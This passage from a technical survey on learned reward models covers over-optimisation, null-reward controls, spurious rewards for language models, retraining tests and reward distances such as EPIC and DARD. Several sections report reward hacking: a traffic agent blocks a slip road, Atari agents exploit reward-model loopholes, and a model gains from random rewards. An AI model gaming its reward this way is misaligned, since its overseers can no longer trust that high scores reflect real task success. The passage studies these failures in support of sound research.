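Reward models trained separately may make different mistakes. Suppose three models rate one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all rate another 0.5. The first answer has the higher average, 0.6, but the second has the higher minimum. Worst-case optimisation uses the minimum, so mistakenly high scores from one or two models can't make up for a low score from another.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways to combine reward models: averaging, worst-case optimisation and a rule that penalises disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, all three improved final performance by up to about 30% over the average result from single models. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the improvement reached about 75%, although averaging still led to over-optimisation. With PPO, worst-case optimisation and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation,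 but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty.

Averaging reward models has worked less well in repeated training. Wolf and colleagues averaged the models from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using only the latest one. Ensembles did better when the individual models were larger, especially with worst-case optimisation. No rule for combining ratings helps if all the models overrate the same answer, which is likely when they share training data and a pretrained starting point.

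The extra computation is easy to reduce. An ensemble of three models runs all three on every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave one model three output layers, each producing its own rating, and reached a true score similar to that of three full models with 1.3 billion parameters each.

### Limits on how far the agent can move

KL penalties have shown mixed benefits. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty acted like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to where it started, but at any given KL divergence the true score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

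*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) compared a KL penalty with a stricter limit on three simulated robots. The paper's method first trains a network to copy the recorded behaviour, then lets the agent choose only actions within a fixed distance of the copied one. All methods with a learned reward used the same million labelled pairs from a simulated teacher. The averages below cover nine datasets.

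| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copying the recorded behaviour | 48.8 |
| Learned reward, no limit | 57.9 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 58.9 |
| Learned reward, restricted actions | 74.4 |
| True reward | 81.2 |

The KL penalty added one point on average, and the restriction on actions added more than 16. In several cases the learned and true scores moved in opposite directions during training, even with the KL penalty. The restriction rules out any better behaviour that lies far from the recordings, and it did slightly worse than the KL penalty on two of the nine datasets. The remaining gap of seven points can't be attributed to the learned reward alone, because the agent trained on the true reward used a different algorithm.

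### Repairing a hand-written reward

If a programmer can write a roughly correct reward, labels can be used to correct its mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies this approach to four simulated tasks. In one, the agent controls self-driving cars on a motorway and earns reward for high average speed. It learns to block the slip road so that other cars can't join and slow the traffic down.

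Their method, PBRR, adds a learned correction to the original reward:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Ask a teacher to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that copies human drivers.
3. Refit the correction to all the comparisons so far. Extra terms in the loss keep it close to zero where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, they favour lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one.
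4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

On all four tasks, PBRR matched or beat every method it was compared with, including learning a reward from scratch, and on most tasks it needed fewer labels. The averages come from only three runs per task. PBRR needs a hand-written reward and a reference policy, though even a random reference policy worked. The simulated teacher compared whole episodes, which last up to 5,760 steps in the task of giving insulin to a diabetic patient. A person would find that much harder than comparing two short clips.

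### Rankings can change with the training budget

Because of over-optimisation, which of two methods is better can depend on when training stops. Suppose method A has the coefficients from the plot, α = 1 and β = 0.4, and method B uses the same learning algorithm with α = 0.8 and β = 0.25. Method B gains less at first, but its true score starts to fall later.

| KL divergence | True score, method A | True score, method B |
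|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 1.35 | 2.24 |

A scores higher in the first row and B scores much higher in the last, so papers that stopped at different rows could reach opposite conclusions from correct numbers. A is also more sample-efficient if the target score is 1.4, but it doesn't reach 2 at any budget.

Papers therefore need to report the length of training and the true score at regular intervals, along with the final score. Reporting only the best score can hide a later drop. Xu and colleagues reported the best policy seen during training, so their averages don't show how far the true score fell afterwards.

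Training past the planned budget can also help show whether the true score will eventually fall. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained longer on rewards repaired with their method, PBRR, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic lockdown tasks. In the insulin task, longer training eventually lowered the true score, even though PBRR had also beaten the other methods there at the original budget.

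## Did the learned reward produce the performance?

An agent trained on a learned reward can score well for reasons unrelated to the reward. It may start from good recorded behaviour or a strong pretrained model, the learning algorithm may favour useful behaviour by itself, or the environment may reveal the goal. To measure the combined effect of these factors, researchers train the same agent, with the same data, budget and settings, on a null reward (zero, constant or random). They credit the learned reward only with the difference between the two scores.

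In the earlier example, a random policy scored 100, the true-reward agent 900 and the learned-reward agent 820, for a normalised score of 0.90. Suppose an agent trained on a null reward reaches 700. The learned reward then accounts for only 120 of the 720 points gained over the random policy. With the null-reward agent as the zero point, the score becomes

$$\frac{\text{learned}-\text{null}}{\text{true}-\text{null}}=\frac{820-700}{900-700}=0.60$$

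If the null-reward agent had reached 890, the denominator would be only 10, and it would be hard to tell a good reward from a useless one on this task. The learned reward might still be excellent, but showing that would require a different task.

### Offline tasks that need no reward

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and takes no environment steps. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran the null-reward control on D4RL, a widely used collection of such recordings. They trained agents with Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), BCQ, BEAR and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), first on the true rewards, then with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and then with every reward set to zero.

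The table shows their AWR results, averaged over three runs. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots. "Random" recordings come from an untrained policy, "medium" recordings from a partly trained policy, and "replay" recordings from that partly trained policy's training history.

| Recordings | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Loss without the true reward |
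|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium replay | −285.8 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | 4,138.2 | 4.6% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0% |
| Hopper, random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0% |
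| Hopper, medium replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 1,045.6 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623.0 | 1.2% |
| Hopper, expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0% |
| Traffic on a ring road | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 | 0.3% |
| Traffic merging | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| Maze, U-shaped | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
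| Maze, medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |

To calculate the last column, write T for the true-reward score, and B and W for the best and worst of the three scores obtained without the true reward. Then

$$\text{loss}=\frac{\max(T-B,\,0)}{T-W}\times 100\%$$

In the U-shaped maze, this is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87%.

Shin and colleagues set the threshold for a useful test at a loss of 20%. Nine of the ten HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets are below it, as is the ring road. On seven of the 14 datasets in the table, including all five for Hopper, the loss is 1.2% or less, even though the trained agents clearly outperform a random policy. The two mazes, the merging task, the random HalfCheetah recordings and one of three datasets from a simulated kitchen passed. The kitchen results deserve little weight because their scores have only one decimal place, and on one dataset the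 paper lists a loss of 16.7% although agents trained on the average reward scored higher than those trained on the true one.

AWR scored poorly on the expert HalfCheetah recordings even with the true reward, so matching that score doesn't amount to expert performance. BEAR is a clearer example, scoring 11,329 on the same recordings with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero. A paper that tested a new reward model this way could report expert performance, and 99% of the true-reward agent's improvement over a random policy, even if the rewards contained no information.

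### What the control does to a published score

Shin and colleagues also tested a learned reward on these datasets. Their method, OPRL, picks pairs of recorded clips on which several reward models disagree, has a simulated teacher compare them, and trains an offline agent on the resulting reward. The table scales its scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. The third column, calculated from the scores above, uses whichever scored highest of the average reward, the zero reward and the random policy.

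| Recordings | Learned reward | Best score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 103.0 | 97.5 | 5.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 93.6 | 103.6 | −10.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 113.7 | 80.0 | 33.7 |
| Maze, U-shaped | 93.5 | 12.8 | 80.7 |
| Maze, medium | 86.4 | 0 | 86.4 |
| Traffic merging | 89.0 | 0 | 89.0 |

On the mazes, the learned reward produced nearly all of the improvement and needed no more than 15 labels. The medium maze therefore does better than the medium HalfCheetah dataset in the last column, although in the second column the maze looks like the method's worst result and HalfCheetah like one of its best.

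The random HalfCheetah recordings are a weaker test than their selection suggests. A null reward already achieves 80% of the improvement there. The agent trained on the true reward scores only 11, compared with about 4,100 on the medium recordings, so a high normalised score on this dataset means matching an agent that can barely run.

### Why a zero reward can be enough

AWR shows most directly how an agent can learn without a reward. It copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better results than expected. The weight of action a in state s is

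$$w(s,a)=e^{(R(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

Here R(s,a) is the return that followed the action in the recordings, V(s) is the average return from that state, and β controls how strongly good results count. With β = 1, an action whose return was 2 above average gets a weight of e², or about 7.4. If all rewards are zero, R and V are also zero, so every action gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and AWR imitates the recordings. If an expert made the recordings, the agent learns to act like an expert.

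The other algorithms don't reduce to imitation as directly, but they are also cautious about actions missing from the recordings. An offline agent can't try an action to check its value estimate, so if it overestimates one of these actions, it would never correct the error. BCQ therefore keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and CQL lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. This pessimism protects the agent from its own errors, but it also makes the quality of the recordings matter more than the reward.

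Imitation fails on the mazes because the recordings show a ball travelling to one random destination after another, so an agent that copies them also wanders. The agent needs a reward to learn which recorded movements lead to the target.

How much the reward matters also depends on the algorithm. The next table gives all four results for the medium replay recordings of HalfCheetah, which mix good and bad behaviour. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the improvement over a random policy with the better null reward, divided by the improvement with the true reward.

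| Algorithm | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Share achieved with a null reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | 95% |
| BCQ | 3,400 | 2,659 | 3,185 | 94% |
| BEAR | 4,998 | 3,920 | 4,283 | 86% |
| CQL | 5,603 | 1,145 | −512 | 24% |

These recordings are a poor test of a reward with AWR but a good one with CQL, which also scored highest with the true reward. A dataset that is generally suitable can also be a poor test with a particular algorithm. On the medium maze, BEAR scored only 18.6 with the true reward, below the random policy's 44.8, so there was no good performance for a learned reward to match. A list of suitable datasets therefore can't replace running the control with the algorithm being used.

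Some earlier results contain an approximate version of this control. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of restricted actions and KL penalties, if we take the agent that only copied the recordings as the baseline, the best learned-reward method achieved 79% of the gain that the true reward made possible. There is no such figure for FOUNDER, the agent that learned from written tasks inside a world model. Training a zero-reward agent on the same recordings would show how much the recordings contributed to FOUNDER's performance.

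Shin and colleagues also designed tasks where imitating the recorded data would achieve little. In one, they recorded a cart moving at random with a pole attached, then used preferences to teach new behaviour. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps in the recordings and 111 after training. For spinning the pole anticlockwise, the average rose from 72 steps to 190. They didn't report a null-reward agent for these tasks, but an agent that copied the recordings would have stayed near the lower figures.

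### Episodes that end early

Agents that learn by acting have no recordings to copy, but they can still learn the task from the environment instead of the learned reward. This happens most often when episodes end at an important event. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step whatever it does, and the episode stops when it falls. It earns 1,000 points if it stays up for 1,000 steps but only 50 if it falls after 50, so it learns to balance even though the reward contains no information about balance.

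The sign of the reward decides what the agent learns. In the five-square corridor from the discussion of reward shaping, the episode ends at square 5 and the discount factor is 0.9. With a constant reward in place of the true one, the discounted returns are:

| Constant reward per step | Walk straight to the end | Never reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.4 | −10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 3.4 | 10 |

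A reward of −1 everywhere makes the shortest route optimal, as the designer wanted, while a reward of +1 everywhere makes it optimal never to arrive. Shin and colleagues cite Freire and colleagues (2020), who found that one of these constant rewards is often enough to imitate agents trained on standard tasks.

The same leak affects offline training. AWR gives more weight to longer recordings when the constant reward is positive, and to shorter ones when it is negative. This probably explains the odd Hopper result on random recordings, where AWR scored 129.8 with the average reward and 29.1 with zero. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, and its average reward is positive. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end early, and AWR's scores there were almost identical with the two null rewards (−49.4 and −48.3). On the same Hopper recordings, BEAR and CQL also scored far higher with the average reward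 than with zero (216 against 86 for BEAR, 512 against 11 for CQL), but BCQ did not.

Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a learned reward, so two reward models that fit the labels equally well can differ by a constant. When episodes vary in length, that constant can turn an agent that finishes quickly into one that never finishes. Other learned rewards have a fixed sign. SERL's reward, the logarithm of a classifier's success probability, is never positive, so each extra step lowers the return or leaves it unchanged. If an episode ends only on success, this favors succeeding sooner, even where the classifier is uninformative. If it can also end on failure, failing quickly may give a higher return than a long attempt.

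In the corridor, a null reward of 0 gives the agent no preference, +1 leads it away from the goal, and −1 leads it to solve the task. A single null reward can therefore miss a leak. When episodes vary in length, the control needs both positive and negative null rewards, and the best of their scores should be subtracted from the learned reward's score.

Christiano and colleagues removed this leak from their 2017 robot tasks by replacing early endings with a penalty. The Atari games still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that a life or a game had ended, so from its side training was one continuous episode. The simulated teacher's labels included a penalty at the end of a game, except in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues used the same setup in 2018.

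Removing the episode endings also changes the task. In Seaquest, for example, the substitute penalty was too small to make surfacing worthwhile. An alternative is to keep the endings and report the null-reward score, which measures the leak.

### The score on the screen

Atari games display the score on the screen, which is also the reward model's input. A model trained on labels derived from that score could learn to read the digits and reward any increase. It would then do well even in situations no teacher had labelled, without learning anything about the game. Its success would therefore not be evidence that learned rewards work on tasks that don't display a score.

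Both studies covered the score with a black rectangle. Christiano and colleagues also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Enduro awards points continuously in proportion to the car's speed, according to Ibarz and colleagues, so reading the speedometer would be almost as good as reading the reward.

Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that a slight difference in the rectangle's position between the expert's recordings and the agent's own play reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. They tried to make the agent less sensitive to such differences by adding noise and regularisation, but every attempt significantly hurt performance.

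Training an agent on a null reward doesn't reveal a leak from a visible score, because an agent trained on zeros has no reason to use the score. To find this leak, researchers need to compare reward models trained with the score visible and with it hidden. Neither study reports this comparison or the results of training an agent on a null reward after removing the leaks. Ibarz and colleagues come closest to the second with their pure imitation agents, which show how well agents perform from demonstrations without labels.

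### Random rewards for a language model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a null reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters built for mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 29.1 percentage points after training with rewards for correct final answers and by 21.4 points after training with random rewards. About 74% of the gain therefore needed no information about which answers were right, leaving 7.7 points attributable to the correct rewards.

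These experiments used verifiable rewards, which are not learned, but the same doubt applies to a learned grader. If random rewards improve a model by 21 points, a similar gain after training on a grader's scores is no evidence that those scores reflect the quality of the answers.

Shao and colleagues also tried systematically wrong rewards. Rewarding answers only for their format raised accuracy by 13.8 points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, more than random rewards did.

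Random rewards shouldn't teach anything, judging by how the training algorithm works. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of G answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r+\epsilon}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward and s_r is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If a coin toss decides r_i, good and bad answers alike should get positive and negative values of A_i equally often. A constant reward makes every A_i zero, so it doesn't change the model. The control for this algorithm therefore has to use random rewards, because a constant reward would test only the starting model.

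Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers, describe a theory that makes the same prediction. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, learning speed is proportional to

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A coin-toss reward gives J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the model should only drift. One reviewed experiment matched this prediction. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, still learned well when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, but it learned nothing when they flipped 50%. Random rewards therefore don't help every Qwen model in every set-up.

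These rewards help even less in other model families. Shao and colleagues found that they often brought no gain for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, and Gupta and Joshi report that some of these models got worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each token, or piece of text. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping stops downward pushes at 0.72 but never stops upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.02 can reach both its limits, 0.016 and 0.024. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but clipping removes more of the downward pushes on tokens that are already likely, so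 the model does more of what it already tended to do.

Qwen2.5-Math already had habits such as writing out a solution as computer code without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers in this style from 65% to over 90%. If code-style answers are more often correct, producing more of them raises accuracy. This would also explain why other model families didn't benefit, since training can't amplify a useful habit that a model doesn't have.

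Later evidence casts doubt on whether clipping is strong enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found the bias too small to carry a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Less varied outputs could raise accuracy if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but the paper warns that a low-entropy policy can settle on poor solutions.

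Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before and training made it better at recalling the answers. In work reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same work found that only correct rewards produced stable gains on a clean benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a mechanism for this, in which spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

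The reconstruction test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included much of MATH-500. It is weaker evidence that recall produced the 21.4-point gain, because a model can memorize a problem and still solve it by reasoning. The gain nearly disappears on AIME 2025, which fits contamination well but also fits the clipping explanation if code-style answers help less on harder problems.

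The remaining explanation attributes the gains mostly to the model's prior, meaning what it can already do. Gupta and Joshi cite gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which Qwen's memory can't easily explain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested this idea by training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards for 500 steps on strings of random tokens in place of the training problems. One version included an instruction to solve the maths problem, and the other had no instruction. The two versions ended with sharply different accuracy, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

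Since the strings contained no mathematics and the rewards no information, the difference must come from the instruction. According to the paper, a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. How much a model improves also depends on its starting state. When the researchers trained two versions of a model on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. The experiment shows that models can improve without remembering the training problems. It doesn't rule out that they remember the test problems, which the reinforced behaviour might help them recall.

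Part of the measured gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. If a model starts with a low score because it formats its answers badly, any training that fixes the format will look like it improved the model's reasoning. This is a serious concern because rewarding format alone produced a gain of 13.8 points. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

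Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. More than one explanation could be right, since clipping could amplify recall just as it amplifies code. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the practical problem is widespread. They recommend random-reward and format-reward baselines, models from more than one family, and test problems published after the model's training data ended.

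## Can the reward be tested apart from the agent?

During joint training, the agent learns from a reward that changes many times. The final version may work well for an agent that is already trained but guide a new one poorly. A high score on the true reward is therefore good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weaker evidence that the final learned reward is good.

Even with a fixed reward, success in one environment doesn't show that the reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, gives the example of a shopping robot whose user likes apricots, tolerates plums and hates durians. If the reward ranks apricots first, durians second and plums third, the robot correctly buys apricots when the shop has them. The mistake only shows when the shop runs out of apricots and the robot buys durians instead of plums.

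Researchers can test a reward by freezing it and training a new agent on it. They can also examine the reward directly, without training an agent.

### Retraining on a frozen reward

After joint training on nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a fixed reward might seem easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the learned reward rose sharply and the game score collapsed as the agent discovered loopholes in the reward model.

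The original agents had less chance to exploit such loopholes, because fresh labels could mark an exploit as bad once it became common. The retrained agents started from scratch and got no new labels to correct their reward, and either difference could have contributed to the failures. Training the original agent further on the frozen reward would help separate these causes. If it also collapsed, the lack of new labels would be enough to explain the failure. The reward came from the best run, which should have helped the retrained agents and makes the three failures more convincing. But one reward per game is too few to estimate how often rewards fail.

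McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested more rewards on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot:

1. An agent and a reward model train together in 50 rounds. A simulated teacher compares 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips. It follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it sometimes prefers the worse clip.
2. The researchers freeze the reward and train five new agents on it, using the same algorithm (SAC) as before.
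3. They measure the new agents' scores on the true reward.
4. They do this for ten separately learned rewards, which gives 50 retrained agents.

They repeated the experiment, training the original agents for different numbers of environment steps, up to 8 million, but always using 2,000 labels. With longer training, the original agents performed better but the retrained agents performed worse. Judging by the original agents alone would therefore have favored the longest training, even though it produced a worse reward for training new agents.

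### How a better agent can leave a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the behaviour the teacher was shown. When 8 million steps are divided into 50 rounds, the agent practises for 160,000 steps between batches of labels, compared with 20,000 when the total is 1 million. In the longer run, the agent therefore runs well by an early round, and most of the later clips show good running. The labelled clips from an example 8-million-step run were concentrated at high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step example covered the range more evenly.

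A reward model fitted to the first kind of data may learn to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but not to reward the progress from flailing to running. The original agent made that progress with help from earlier versions of the reward, whereas a retrained agent has only the final version.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A direct test would replace some of the clips from the 8-million-step runs with clips of poor running, keep the number of labels the same and see whether the retrained agents improved. The effect may also depend on the task. In a 10-by-10 grid world, longer original training did not significantly harm the retrained agents, which did slightly better than the original ones. HalfCheetah's true reward is simple, close to a weighted sum of the reward model's inputs, so the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

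Another grid experiment shows that a change to the reward model can affect retrained agents even if it barely affects the original agents. A wall with a narrow doorway divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half, where the agent earns reward, and an outside half. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the reward model was trained on few labels for the outside. With a single reward network, some retrained agents did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse, some with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every retrained agent did at least as well as its original.

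Single networks sometimes gave very high rewards to outside squares that the labels hardly covered, and a retrained agent could head for those squares. Averaging the five networks lowers these high rewards. If the networks' errors were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The ensemble hardly changed the original agents' scores, so an ablation based on those scores would have made it look almost useless.

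Some experiments include retraining by design. Kharyal and colleagues, who developed the rating method R4, also tested it on three simulated tasks by fitting a reward to recorded episodes, freezing it, and training new agents on it. These agents learned significantly faster or reached higher final returns than agents trained on rewards from an earlier rating method, RbRL. The recordings came from an agent trained on the true reward, and the researchers drew equal numbers from every rating class. This gave the reward models examples of bad, middling and good behaviour, a range that McKinney and colleagues found lacking when the original agent had trained for a long time. Both methods used balanced data, however, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the balance helped.

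### Does it matter if only the policy is wanted?

A developer who needs a policy for only one fixed environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method learns a policy from preferences and uses rewards only as a helpful intermediate step. On this view, the original agent's score alone can show that the agent is good, but not that the reward function is.

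The difference matters most when someone wants to reuse the reward, for example with a stronger learning algorithm, a larger network or a slightly different robot. If a reward works only for the agent it was trained with, each new agent needs its own labels.

A failed retraining test is also a warning about the original policy. Even if the original agent has not found the loopholes in the frozen reward, further training without new labels could lead it to them. This is less of a concern if the policy will not be trained further.

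Passing the test is not conclusive either. A good reward can fail because the algorithm didn't learn well from it, and a bad one can pass because the test environment never exposes its mistakes. The test is expensive too, since every reward needs several complete training runs. These weaknesses led researchers to look for measures that don't require training an agent on the reward:

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs |
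|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Rewards for single transitions | The true reward and a sample of transitions |
| DARD | Rewards for single transitions | The same, plus a model that predicts the next state |
| TAC | Rankings of recorded behaviour | Recordings ranked by the true reward or by a teacher |
| PPAC | Rankings of policies | Recordings of an expert and of a worse policy, and an environment to run new policies in |

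A transition is one step from a state s to the next state s′ by way of an action a.

### EPIC

Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or shaping it with a potential, changes its values but leaves the best policy the same. The average difference between the learned and true rewards would therefore be a poor test. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that removes these harmless differences before comparing the rewards.

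The first stage removes shaping. It replaces each reward R with a canonical version,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping has raised the potential of s′, the first term on the right is higher by γ times that amount and the second is lower by the same amount, so the change cancels. The potential of s cancels in a similar way.

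The five-square corridor from the discussion of reward shaping, with the same potentials and discount factor, shows this with numbers. If all five squares are equally likely in the random draws, the calculation gives:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical version of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 | −2 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0.7 | −2 |
| 4 to 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 8 |

The second stage removes differences of scale. It calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to the Pearson distance:

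$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

A small distance also limits regret. If we rescale both canonical rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the sample, the average squared difference between them is 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D². Now take the best policy for each reward, and suppose that at any time step neither makes a given transition more than K times as often as it appears in the sample. Each policy's return can then differ between the two rescaled rewards by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). Adding the errors for both policies gives

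$$\text{regret}\le\frac{4K\sigma D}{1-\gamma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical true reward before rescaling.

The limit is often too loose to be useful. With D = 0.05, K = 10, σ = 1 and γ = 0.99, it allows a regret of 200. If every reward lies within two standard deviations of the mean, the best and worst possible returns differ by at most 400. If an optimal policy makes a transition that the sample lacks, no finite K exists, so there is no limit on regret. This is the error-regret mismatch again: the average error is small, but the error is large on transitions that the data rarely cover.

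Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC distances with the results of retraining in PointMaze, a simulated maze. They fitted one reward to values of the true reward and another to comparisons, and learned two more from demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They then trained new agents in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances below use transitions from a random policy.

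| Reward | EPIC distance | Original agent | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | – | −5.99 | −6.05 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.042 | – | −6.99 | −6.51 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.051 | – | −6.62 | −7.02 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.488 | −9.44 | −28.5 | −11.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.548 | −6.69 | −6.91 | −28.5 |

Retraining on the last reward gives a return close to that of the true reward in the original maze, but a very poor one when the wall moves. The reward's large EPIC distance was a sign of this problem, which retraining in the same maze would not have revealed. EPIC was less useful for choosing between the two better rewards, since each gave the higher return in one of the mazes. With only four learned rewards, the experiment is better evidence that EPIC can roughly separate good rewards from bad ones than that it can rank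 them precisely.

A rising EPIC distance also doesn't always mean that retrained agents will perform worse. In the 10-by-10 grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that the distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps of original training, but the retrained agents' scores did not fall significantly.

### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's random draws include transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from square 1 straight to square 5 in the corridor. A hand-written reward still gives a sensible value there, but a learned reward wasn't trained on such jumps and may give them any value. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) compares this to asking for the reward of a home robot that teleports across the room.

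Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces the random next states with ones predicted by a transition model, which can be a simulator or a trained network:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the second stage is the same Pearson distance. In the last term, the step from S′ to S″ may be impossible, because S″ follows from s′ rather than S′, but the two states are usually close together.

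Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on two tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent moves to a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They trained agents on each reward and scored the agents on the true reward. The table shows averages over five runs, and the distances are based on transitions from a random policy.

| Task | Reward | EPIC | DARD | Trained agent's return |
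|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| | Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| | Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 |
| | Fitted to shaped reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| | Fitted to comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| | Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| | Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
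| | Fitted to shaped reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| | Fitted to comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

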